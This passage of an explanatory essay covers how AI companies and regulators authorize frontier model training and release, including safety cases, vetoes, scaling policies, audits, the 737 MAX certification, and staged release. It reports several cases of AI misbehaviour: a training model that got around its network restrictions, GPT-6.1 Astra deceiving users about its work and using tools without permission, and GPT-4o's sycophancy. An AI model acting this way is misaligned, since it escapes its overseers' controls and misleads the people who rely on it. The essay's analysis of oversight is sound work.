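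The people who give permission can also change the standard for giving it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI reserved the option to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

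That month, OpenAI also had to decide how to handle Astra, an unreleased model. Early test results were strong enough that the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, so it tightened its controls before it had a firm answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Meanwhile, the company had kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards and looked for more evidence of alignment, which means that a model acts as people intend (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). In both cases, OpenAI treated incomplete evidence as a reason to keep restrictions in place.

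On September 28, OpenAI proposed a more formal version of this for training. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company writes that it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The procedure has several steps, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site:

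1. The team that wants to train the model writes the safety case.
2. Another colleague writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
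4. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company immediately starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The senior leaders in charge of a run are also accountable for its safety case, and OpenAI makes safety part of their performance reviews. These guidelines specify who is accountable for an authorization and the grounds for withdrawing it, both of which companies often leave vague.

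OpenAI was still putting its guidelines into practice when it published them, and it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star." *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out. But he would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all.

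A veto protects people only if its holder is willing to use it. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in October that the problem was the company's culture, which rushed from launch to launch and left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its practices. An outsider could learn more about who is right from a record of how often leaders had used their vetoes, and over what, than from the rule that grants them that power.

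By November, OpenAI was also describing reviews for the later stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, when OpenAI is less sure how the model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees or customers have the model, the model's own good behavior matters more. Good results at one stage may therefore concern a safeguard that contributes little at the next, which is a reason to require a new decision each time. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open how many the group sees.

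OpenAI has also built a way to withdraw permission quickly. Its "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In September, after a model in training got around its network restrictions, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to delay development that might be dangerous with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that, under the new version, the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of its safety plans, and Risk Reports that outside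 experts are to review.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's policy calls for a Risk Report every three to six months. The policy also gives the chief executive, another senior executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that helps choose the board) a chance to block big advances in capability. Mowshowitz reads the policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

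The argument from competition deserves some weight, because one company's refusal to operate its model prevents less harm if attackers can already get the same help from a rival's model. But someone has to check that the rival's model is equally capable and equally easy to misuse. The argument also has no bearing on whether the company's own safeguards work. An executive who relies on it should record it as a reason for accepting the residual risk, so that nobody later mistakes it for evidence that the risk is small.

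Anthropic has changed the policy since February. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to how the company governs and reviews its risk reports. In November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Swedish news site. To know which promises apply to a particular model, a reader needs the version of the policy that was in force when Anthropic approved that model.

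### The refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the results of its own tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal (quoted by thezvi) that the model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

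The comparison with GPT-6 Astra made the decision easier because OpenAI's leaders could see that the new model was worse than one already in use. They did not have to agree on exactly how much deception is acceptable. Such a comparison would not catch a fault that both models shared. It also would not help when a dangerous capability first appears, because there would be no earlier model with that capability to compare.

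The decision was also limited in scope, since OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it in later products. The company had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it still had a new model to sell, although Anthropic had just released a strong competitor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business. In 2025, OpenAI had launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease. This time the concerns came with bad test results, and the company acted on them. That is a good sign about its procedure, but outsiders would learn more if it refused to release a model when it had nothing else new to sell.

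### Publication, audit and permission

Most laws on advanced AI let the developer decide whether to release a model. They differ in what the developer has to disclose, who checks it, and whether a government can intervene after release.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, mainly requires developers to publish information, and no state official has to approve a model. According to TensorFeed, the law covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious incidents to the state. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives readers some reason to trust a statement published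 under the law more than an ordinary company announcement.

Illinois' SB 315 adds an independent audit of whether a large developer complies with its own safety framework. The audit can reveal that a company failed to run the tests it promised. However, a company can pass the audit with a weak safeguard if its framework requires too little.

The European Union has stronger powers, though it mostly uses them after release. A developer can put a general-purpose model on the European market without prior permission if it meets the AI Act's requirements. For the most capable models, these include testing the model and reducing serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's availability or order the developer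 to withdraw it.

In September 2026, the largest American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they accepted independent assessments of their safety controls. OpenAI cited the accord in November when it announced agreements with the outside evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators can get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and the researchers who did the work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

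Apollo, for example, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Even with full access, evaluators would supply evidence, and OpenAI's leaders would still decide whether to permit operation.

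Courts may also get involved. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging a loss of control over its models. In September, Florida's attorney general had asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party approved its guardrails. If a court granted that request, OpenAI would have to satisfy an outsider before continuing, somewhat as a nuclear operator has to wait for the regulator's finding.

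The companies themselves have proposed stricter rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. In December, OpenAI proposed that leading developers agree on capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. The effect of either proposal would depend heavily on who judges whether the evidence is adequate, because a developer that judges its own evidence would mainly have to write down its reasons.

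### How people misread the 737 MAX's certificate

Official approval can persuade people that a system is safe even when the officials never examined the dangerous part. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the airplanes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, the software that could push the nose down.

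Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the horizontal stabilizer on the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that the software would also work at low speeds. Some FAA officials who needed to know about this change were unaware of it. Boeing employees also did much of the certification work on the agency's behalf, under a long-standing system of delegation.

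The certificate legally authorized airlines to fly the airplane, but it provided almost no evidence about whether MCAS was safe, because officials who did not know how powerful the software had become would have signed whether or not the new version was dangerous. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the airplane had complied with the rules. In *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a U.S. House committee concluded that if a compliant airplane could crash twice in five months, something was wrong with the rules.

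After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The agency accepted this risk temporarily, letting airlines keep flying the airplane while Boeing worked on new software, on the assumption that pilots would follow an emergency procedure. Passengers who saw that the airplane was still certified had no way of knowing about the estimate.

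The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, after many other countries had done so. It allowed flights again in November 2020, with new pilot training and a version of MCAS that compares two sensors and cannot keep pushing the nose down against the pilots. It would have helped to ask what the people who approved the airplane knew about MCAS, and whether anyone had changed it since. A business customer who sees that the chat service's company has approved it can ask the same questions about its classifier.

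### When a staged release is justified

If companies and regulators waited until tests had removed all serious doubt, they would almost never permit anything. Delay also has drawbacks. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding security flaws, to discover 81 serious vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that nobody had known about. OpenAI also says the model helped write working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in Linux. If defenders cannot use such a model, criminals with other tools may find the same flaws first. Amodei argues against stopping AI development, because AI has benefits and authoritarian states might get ahead, though he wants companies to slow down.

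Some evidence also comes only from use. The flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, for instance, became clear only after the public release. The chat company's engineers can't know which harmless questions biologists will ask until some biologists use the service.

A staged release lets a company get some of the benefits and evidence while exposing fewer people to the risk. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected technology and security companies access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic was the first AI company to release a new model this way. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a few vetted customers in November and planned to extend access to all approved customers of its security program "over the coming weeks."

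That is a timetable, and a company also needs to decide what it must learn before it lets more people in. For the chat service, the head of deployment could keep the yearly chance of a detailed answer near 5 percent at every stage. The required evidence then grows with the number of expected attempts:

| Stage | Serious attempts expected per year | Highest acceptable success rate | Trials needed without a success |
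|---|---|---|---|
| 40 vetted researchers | 5 | 1% | 300 |
| 1,000 verified professionals | 20 | 0.26% | About 1,200 |
| The public | 100 | 0.05% | About 6,000 |

The researchers' own use will not supply those trials. If 40 honest biologists use the service for six months and nobody gets help with a weapon, the company has learned almost nothing about whether the classifier stops attackers, because a broken one would have had the same record. It will have learned how often the classifier interferes with legitimate work and whether staff can keep up with the flagged exchanges. To test the classifier against attackers, the company has to keep paying people to attack the service. Automation may make this cheaper. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for attacking its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic says the system met its goal of at least matching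 the combined findings of its paid outside testers.

The company also has to be able to reverse each stage. It can close an account within minutes, but if it publishes a model's weights, it can't retrieve the copies that people have downloaded. Even closing an account can't take back an answer that someone has already read. If a product's mistakes are small and visible, a company can release it to a few people, watch for failures and fix them. With weapons requests, the first failure may be a disaster, so the company should decide whether to widen access based on what it learns from blocked attempts and from attacks it pays testers to make, not on the absence of incidents so far.

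For the same reason, each stage needs its own authorization, with a new estimate of the residual risk and a new signature. If the company can't get 6,000 trials with difficult requests without a failure, it can keep the service limited to the researchers. It could also offer the public a different model that contains too little information about pathogens to give dangerous help even when the classifier fails.
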